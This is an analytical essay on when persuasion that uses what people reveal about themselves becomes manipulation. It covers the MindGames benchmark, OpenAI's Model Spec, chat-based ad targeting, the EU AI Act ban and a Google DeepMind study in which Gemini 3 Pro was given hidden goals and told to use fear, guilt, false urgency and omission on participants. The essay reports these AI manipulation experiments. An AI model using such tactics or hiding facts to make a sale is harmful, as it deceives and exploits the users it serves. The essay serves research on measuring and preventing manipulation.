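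Susser and colleagues could answer part of this by saying that the car salesman attempted to manipulate the buyer and deserves blame for the attempt, just as a thief who finds the safe empty does. But Adams didn't attempt to hide anything, so his case remains a counterexample. Noggle's 2025 account fits his case better because it defines pressure as manipulative when it leads people to act against their own better judgment, which they can do while knowing exactly what is happening.

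Disclosing a purpose is still useful. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though it sometimes misleads. It is also unclear how much a company would have to disclose about an AI system. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that they are dealing with an AI system.

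A stricter rule would require people to consent to how the persuader uses their answers. Carroll and colleagues come close to this rule in arguing that people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it are persuaded, not manipulated. This explains why it is acceptable for Marta to nag Tom about going to the gym if he has asked her to.

This rule has to require consent to the actual use of the answers. Otherwise, the salesman could satisfy it by asking, "May I use your answers to find you the right freezer?" Tom would agree, and the salesman could then use the answers to avoid the subject of noise. Few customers would agree if he asked, "May I use your answers to decide which faults to keep from you?" People do accept something like this in a card game, where everyone hides their hand and tries to read everyone else's, and a participant in MindGames could accept it too.

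Consent may not be necessary, though. Someone trying to talk a stranger down from a bridge can ask what he lives for and use the answer without asking permission. Requiring consent also risks circularity. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation invalidates consent, so a persuader who uses a few friendly questions to manipulate someone into agreeing to answer more can't rely on that agreement.

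### Telling the target everything relevant

The salesman and the MindGames player both withhold a fact that would have changed the target's choice. Both would break a rule that persuaders must disclose all relevant facts. So would anyone who wins at MindGames, since a player who discloses everything loses.

As it stands, the rule is too strict. Marta can make only a few points before Tom loses interest. Teachers leave out exceptions until their pupils have learned a general rule, and a person selling a house needn't tell buyers the lowest price she would accept.

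It is also too lenient. Janice's father may not have left out any relevant facts. A salesman could hand Tom a thirty-page brochure that mentions the rattle on page 22. A surgeon who says that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation has, in a sense, also said that 10 per cent die, but patients are more likely to agree to it when they hear the survival rate.

Even when a persuader has to leave something out, the choice of what to omit can still be manipulative. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about nudges, which are subtle changes to how people encounter a choice, such as putting healthy food at eye level. Some defenders say that choosing what goes at eye level can't be manipulative, since something has to go there. The encyclopedia replies that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to shove his rival for a job out of the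 door.

A better rule would be that persuaders should decide what to leave out by how much each fact matters to the target's decision, not by which side it favours. One test is whether the persuader would have mentioned the same fact if it had been good news. If the salesman would have told Tom about a silent motor, he should tell him about a rattling one. This rule lets Marta stop after three points and the teacher postpone the exceptions. The house seller can also keep her lowest price to herself, because it is a fact about her and not about the house.

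Asking a question makes this rule more demanding. If the salesman knows nothing about Tom, he may reasonably leave out the rattle, along with many other details. Once Tom tells him about the bedroom, the salesman knows that noise matters. Tom may also now take the salesman's silence about noise to mean that the motor is quiet. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of misleading with the truth, in which someone keeps another person off a plane by telling them about real crashes.

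The salesman has some grounds to reply that everyone knows what salesmen are like, and that Tom should have asked. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, and the terms between a salesman and a customer are looser than those between a sister and a brother. But a salesman who asks Tom about his needs and offers to help him choose is claiming to be more of an adviser than a salesman, and Tom may hold him to that.

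### The target's interest and later approval

A persuader who asks first and uses the answers for the target's benefit can still be manipulative. Judging by benefit alone would clear the counsellor and condemn the salesman, but it would also clear a great deal of manipulation. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may do the right thing overall, but it would still have been better to find another way to help her.

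Honest persuasion can also be against a person's interest. If Marta asks Tom to spend his only free weekend helping her move house, tells him exactly how heavy the piano is and gets him to agree, he loses his weekend but she hasn't manipulated him. Defenders of the rule can reply that harm makes manipulation worse and that a large benefit can sometimes justify it. Both claims are plausible, but they are about whether manipulation is justified, not whether Marta's request was manipulative.

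The fifth test of success, whether the target would endorse the change if fully informed, could also separate manipulation from fair persuasion. The MindGames player fails this test by design, and the salesman fails it if Tom would have refused the freezer had he known it was noisy. Marta has told Tom everything, so if he doesn't want to help her move, he can refuse before he agrees to anything.

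People can endorse a result and still object to how they were influenced, as Harold might when he learned that Grace had lied to him about the t-shirts. The influence may also have produced their approval. Janice, for example, could come to share her parents' fear of New York and be grateful that she stayed at home. Someone can also regret a decision without having been manipulated. If Marta recommends a recipe book in good faith and the recipes turn out to be terrible, a fully informed Tom would not have bought it.

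These objections suggest three changes to the test. It should include only the facts that the persuader knew or should have known, so that Marta no longer counts as manipulative. It should consider whether the target endorses the method as well as the result, so that Grace does count as manipulative. And it should use the target's view from both before and after the conversation. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for social media, where a company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its site next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. They note that the company may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers.

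With these changes, later approval is a better guide than the target's interest, but it can't replace the rule about selecting facts. Tom can judge the salesman's method only after someone tells him what the salesman left out.

### What persuasion success leaves out

Suppose two salesmen each sell the freezer to 60 out of 100 customers, and someone then tells all the buyers about the rattle. Afterwards, 57 of the first salesman's buyers still want the freezer, and only 20 of the second's do. Both salesmen have the same success rate, but the first sold mostly to people who didn't mind the noise, and the second to people who didn't know about it.

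A low success rate doesn't clear a persuader of manipulation either, since a manipulator may be bad at it. Success also doesn't show whether the persuader asked anything. In their 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues also tested o3 on human targets instead of the program. It persuaded them at least as well as human persuaders did, while asking about their mental states less often than it had asked the program.

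*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures how an AI system tries to influence people separately from whether it succeeds. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, the researchers counted how often the system used manipulative cues. They also measured how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour on public policy, finance and health, compared with people who had read information cards instead. Counting cues can reveal a system that tries to manipulate people and fails, but only when the manipulation is visible in the text. The salesman's pitch to Tom was friendly and accurate, so a reader would have to know about the motor to see what was wrong with it.

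Researchers therefore also need a record of what the persuader knew. With an AI system, they can control what it knows and run the same conversation many times. In half the conversations, they could tell the system that the motor rattles, and in the other half that the motor is silent. If the system mentions the motor mostly when it is silent, it is choosing facts by whether they help its case.

They could also vary Tom's answer. Suppose the motor always rattles, but Tom mentions the bedroom in only half the conversations. A persuader who uses the answer to help him should bring up the rattle more often after hearing about the bedroom, while one who uses it against him should bring it up less often. If mentioning the bedroom makes no difference, the persuader is giving everyone the same pitch. That pitch may still be misleading, but not because the persuader asked first.

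Researchers need to measure the target's experience separately. They can ask people what they thought the persuader's goal was and how they thought it was using their answers, then compare those beliefs with what the persuader was doing. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may agree that a system influenced them just because someone asks. After the conversation, researchers can reveal whatever the persuader left out, let people choose again, and ask whether they approve of how it treated them.

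A change in belief is hard to interpret without such measurements. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation, and uses shifts in belief to judge whether it helps. If people's beliefs shift less with the interface, it may have protected them from manipulation, or it may have made them suspicious of good arguments too. Similarly, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that researchers have to test, not assume, that manipulative technology makes people less autonomous.

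MindGames could measure some of this with a small change. At present, a player has to withhold facts to win, so a win doesn't show whether the player would have preferred to disclose them. Researchers could add games in which the persuader's proposal is the target's best option and full disclosure wins. These games would distinguish persuaders that ask what the target values and then tell it everything relevant from those that keep hiding their proposal's drawbacks when they no longer need to.

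## Deployed assistants, and the rules and tests that apply to them

People often tell an AI assistant what they know and want before it asks them anything. Suppose Tom types, "I get home twenty minutes before the kids need to eat, and I can't really cook. What can I make without meat?" He has volunteered the obstacle that Marta had to ask about. He has no reason to exaggerate, because he wants help with dinner and doesn't think anyone is selling him anything. Whether he is wise to be so candid depends on what else the company behind the assistant does with his words.

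### What assistants learn, and when they ask

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to avoid trivial questions and to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person. If a request is unclear, the model should make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. It should be quicker to ask before doing something costly or hard to undo. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant lists the flights, the hotel area and a budget of $4,000, then waits for corrections.

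This fits the usual reasoning about the value of information. If the assistant suggests a recipe that Tom dislikes, he can get another in seconds, so a question would save him little. A wrong flight is much harder to fix. Listing assumptions is an efficient way to ask, since the user only has to correct the mistakes. However, a busy user may overlook a plausible mistake.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, assistants asked for clarification in only about 2 per cent of their turns, so most of their information about users probably comes from what users volunteer.

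An assistant may also have information from earlier conversations. OpenAI says in its help pages that ChatGPT can refer back to a user's questions about an advertisement in later chats if the user has turned on the "reference chat history" setting. The Model Spec lists a user's history as something a model should consider when interpreting a request. An assistant with this memory starts in something like the revealed condition of MindGames.

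Memory saves the user from repeating things, but Tom may not remember what he said three months ago or realise that the assistant is using it. The information may also be out of date. Rahman and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot can briefly shift the values people report, so an assistant that stored what Tom said might mistake a temporary shift for a lasting priority.

### Advertising based on conversations

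Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the advertisements and other content they see on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta says more than a billion people use Meta AI every month (PPC Land, *Meta plans to use AI chat data for ad targeting starting December*). The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads* gives the example of someone who discusses hiking with Meta AI and then sees more hiking advertisements, posts and groups. Nusca's (2025) *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* reports that users can't opt out, though Meta automatically excludes some conversations.

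Particle.news' *Meta to Use Meta AI Chat Conversations to Personalize Feeds and Ads* lists the subjects Meta excludes from ad targeting: religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs and union membership. It also reports that the first rollout leaves out the European Union. The list covers people's beliefs and group memberships, but not most of the practical pressures on them. If Tom tells Meta AI about his low iron, that presumably counts as health. But his twenty-minute dinners and a remark that he is short of money don't appear to be excluded, and an advertiser might learn more about how to persuade him from these than from his politics.

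In its *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, objects that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but disclosed only two years later that it would use people's conversations with them for advertising. Meta then emailed users a brief notice that it would use their "interactions with AIs" to personalise their experiences and ads. Particle.news reports that Meta uses only conversations from 16 December onwards, which partly answers the objection. But by then, many people had spent two years getting used to talking to Meta AI under different terms.

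OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the ads help pay for the Free and Go versions. OpenAI says that its more expensive versions will have no ads. It tells advertisers that the system selects ads by considering the "context and intent" of the current conversation. Advertisers can also describe the kinds of conversation in which their product might be relevant. If the user allows personalisation, the system also uses signals from their wider activity in ChatGPT. If the user declines, it still uses the current topic and limited information such as general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

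OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and it currently doesn't accept political ads. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) links such limits to the personal nature of conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI also says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reports the company's further claims that the ads run on separate systems and that advertisers can't change or rank the answers and never see users' chats. Outsiders could check whether ads influence the answers by asking versions of ChatGPT with and without ads the same questions, as long as both used the same underlying model.

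What users tell ChatGPT affects the ads they see, even if ads never affect its answers. Suppose Tom asks ChatGPT about freezers, and it asks where he plans to put one. He says it will stand outside his children's bedroom. This helps ChatGPT recommend a quiet model, but it also gives the ad system a clearer idea of what he wants. Tom may be glad to see an ad for a quiet freezer, and nobody has manipulated him. Still, information he gave to get advice was also useful to a seller. A company that earns more from relevant ads also has a financial reason to build an assistant that asks more questions, whether or not it acts on it.

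It is hard to tell whether advertising of this kind changes what people buy. OpenAI gives advertisers totals such as views and clicks, which don't show whether an ad caused a purchase. Suppose 1,000 people who have discussed freezers with ChatGPT see an ad for one model, and 50 of them buy it. If 45 would have bought it anyway, the ad sold five freezers. The company would have to withhold the ad from a random group of similar users to find that number. It would also need a group whose ads ignored the conversation to find out what the conversation contributed. Comparing users who allow personalisation with those who decline it wouldn't be enough, because people who decline may be warier of advertising in general, and their ads still depend on the current topic.

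### OpenAI's rules on manipulation and selling

In one of the Model Spec's "red-line principles", OpenAI promises not to allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or to undermine human autonomy. The principle doesn't define manipulation. A separate rule, which no user or business can override, forbids the models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other language model provider.

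The Model Spec illustrates the second rule with a user who has the free version of ChatGPT and is curious about upgrading. The user mostly wants quick coding hints and help with emails, and money is tight. A good reply compares the versions and says that the free one may be enough, while a bad reply tells the user to "definitely upgrade". The bad reply is easy to spot because it ignores what the user has said. A more skilful pitch would use those details, perhaps by suggesting that one better email could win the user a better job. That would also break the rule, because the model should avoid steering people towards paid versions unless this clearly suits their stated goals and circumstances.

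But the rule doesn't cover the revenue of a business that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model. In another of the Model Spec's examples, a shop called Acme tells the model not to bring up other shops and to steer customers back to Acme's products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the model correctly offers a similar one from Acme. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about instructions like these. If Tom bought his freezer through such a chatbot, the promise about manipulation would protect him, but the rule against upselling would not. The chatbot would be allowed to leave out the rattle unless OpenAI counted that as manipulation.

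Other parts of OpenAI's policy bear on this case, but less firmly. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition, that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. It also wrote that users and developers can override most of the document. According to thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that edition had a specific rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

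Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation more fully, as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this definition, manipulation harms people even when it fails, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves. The paper calls this process harm and distinguishes it from outcome harm, which occurs when a successful attempt leads someone to act against their own interest. The chatbot that hides the rattle could cause both, if leaving out a fact that Tom has shown he cares about counts as misrepresentation.

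### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The main ban applies when three conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
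3. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that distort behaviour in similarly harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation.

The European Commission adopted guidelines on these bans on 4 February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the law firm Freshfields says the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. Although the Act uses the word "purposefully", the Commission doesn't require any human to have intended to deceive, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A company therefore couldn't defend a deceptive chatbot by showing that the chatbot had learned to deceive in training.

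The Commission contrasts manipulation with what it calls lawful persuasion. In DLA Piper's summary, it may appeal to people's emotions as well as their reason, but people have to be told what the system is for and how it works. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes it as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. Using AI to fit ads to people's preferences is "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, as long as the system doesn't use prohibited techniques or exploit vulnerabilities. Asking Tom what he values and then recommending a product is therefore not illegal in itself.

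Suppose a shop's chatbot tells Tom that it works for the shop and will use his answers to choose a freezer for him. It asks what matters to him, learns about the bedroom, and recommends a quiet freezer. This looks like lawful persuasion.

Suppose the chatbot recommends the rattling freezer, praises its low running costs and doesn't mention the noise. A court might find this deceptive, and Tom buys something he would otherwise have refused, so the first two conditions could hold. The third probably doesn't, since a noisy freezer is a nuisance and not a significant harm. DLA Piper reports that systems unlikely to cause significant harm in principle fall outside the ban. Tom might still have a remedy under EU consumer law, which covers misleading omissions.

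Finally, suppose the chatbot sells loans. Tom says that he is behind on his rent and that all he cares about is a low monthly payment. The chatbot offers him one, but makes it hard to see that he will repay twice what he borrows. Like the freezer chatbot, it uses his answer to decide what to keep from him. But here the harm may be serious enough for the first ban to apply, and the second may apply as well because the chatbot exploits his financial situation.

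The ban thus depends on the stakes, unlike most philosophical accounts of manipulation. It covers the worst uses of what people reveal about themselves and leaves ordinary selective selling to other laws. Telling Tom that he is talking to an AI system wouldn't by itself make any of these conversations lawful. That disclosure is a separate duty under the Act, as Privacy World explains, and Tom wouldn't learn from it what the system is trying to sell or why it is asking questions.

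### How Google DeepMind tested for manipulation

The ban is hard to apply before anyone has used a system, because nobody has been harmed yet. In a human study, Google DeepMind looked for earlier warning signs, both in a model's messages and in their effect on people. The study expands on results first published in the company's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the public policy experiments, the question might be whether police should use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. For half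 of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

A second language model checked the policy conversations for eight techniques:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on people or institutions around the user
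- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal.

The next table covers participants who started on the opposite side from the one the cards or the model favoured. It shows the percentage who changed sides, calculated from the study's counts.

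| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |

On policy and finance, the model persuaded many more people than the cards did, but instructing it to manipulate made no significant difference. In the policy conversations, the instruction made manipulative techniques more than three times as frequent, but only about 3 percentage points more people changed sides. On health, the model beat the cards only when it was instructed to manipulate. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on health made it less engaging. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users.

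People who changed their minds didn't always act on it. In the finance experiments, 52 per cent of those who read the cards put some of a real bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 60 per cent of those who talked to the model given only a goal and 62 per cent of those who talked to the one told to manipulate. In the health experiments, the manipulative model changed many people's preferences, but only 11 per cent gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, compared with 10 per cent of those who read the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

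Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not show how a model will affect people in another.

The techniques had mixed associations with success. People were less likely to move in the model's direction in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, while maligning a group or casting doubt on outside sources was associated with more change. The model may have used fear and guilt on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't show that those appeals backfire. The researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, and they revised the correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

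The counts of techniques are also rough. The checking model agreed with experts 94.8 per cent of the time on clear examples, but with ordinary human raters only 57.3 per cent of the time on a harder set. Experts who reviewed a few of the harder cases agreed with the model only slightly more than expected by chance. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is more trustworthy than either figure, because the same model scored both groups.

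In the finance conversations, the model's goal was to promote one of the funds, but participants mostly didn't notice. Afterward, they rated their agreement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.8 out of 5, whether or not the model had instructions to manipulate.

The researchers also ran policy conversations in which a language model played the participant. Manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies when they told Gemini to manipulate and 22.3 per cent when they gave it only the goal. Both rates were at least twice those with real people, so developers who test only on simulated users may get a poor estimate of how a model treats its customers. When the researchers instead told the model to help the simulated participant decide, the rate fell to 1.9 per cent. This suggests that an assistant's manipulation may come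 more from being given something to sell than from its habits when it is simply trying to help.

### What the tests don't count

The study doesn't measure how many questions the model asked before it argued, or what it did with the answers. The other tests the researchers review don't seem to measure this either. They describe one as a test for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery and tricks to keep users talking, and another as a test of whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks.

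The eight techniques also don't include leaving out a fact that matters to the person, so the chatbot that kept quiet about the rattle would be scored as using none of them. The comparison group doesn't show the effect of such omissions either, because the cards were one-sided too. The study measures what the model added to a one-sided case, so it doesn't show what people would have chosen after hearing both sides.

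The researchers hope to release their data, which could fill some of these gaps. Anyone with the transcripts could count the questions a model asked before its first argument and check whether it changed its case after the answers. Omissions would be easier to find than in most conversations, because the study's materials list the main points for and against each option. One of the sleep supplements works within 20 minutes for most users but leaves 30 per cent of them groggy the next morning. If a participant mentioned early meetings, a reader could check whether a model promoting that supplement brought up the grogginess or avoided it. Participants had already read about this side effect, so avoiding it would do less harm than in a shop, but the model's choice would still show whether it was using the answer to help them or to make the sale.
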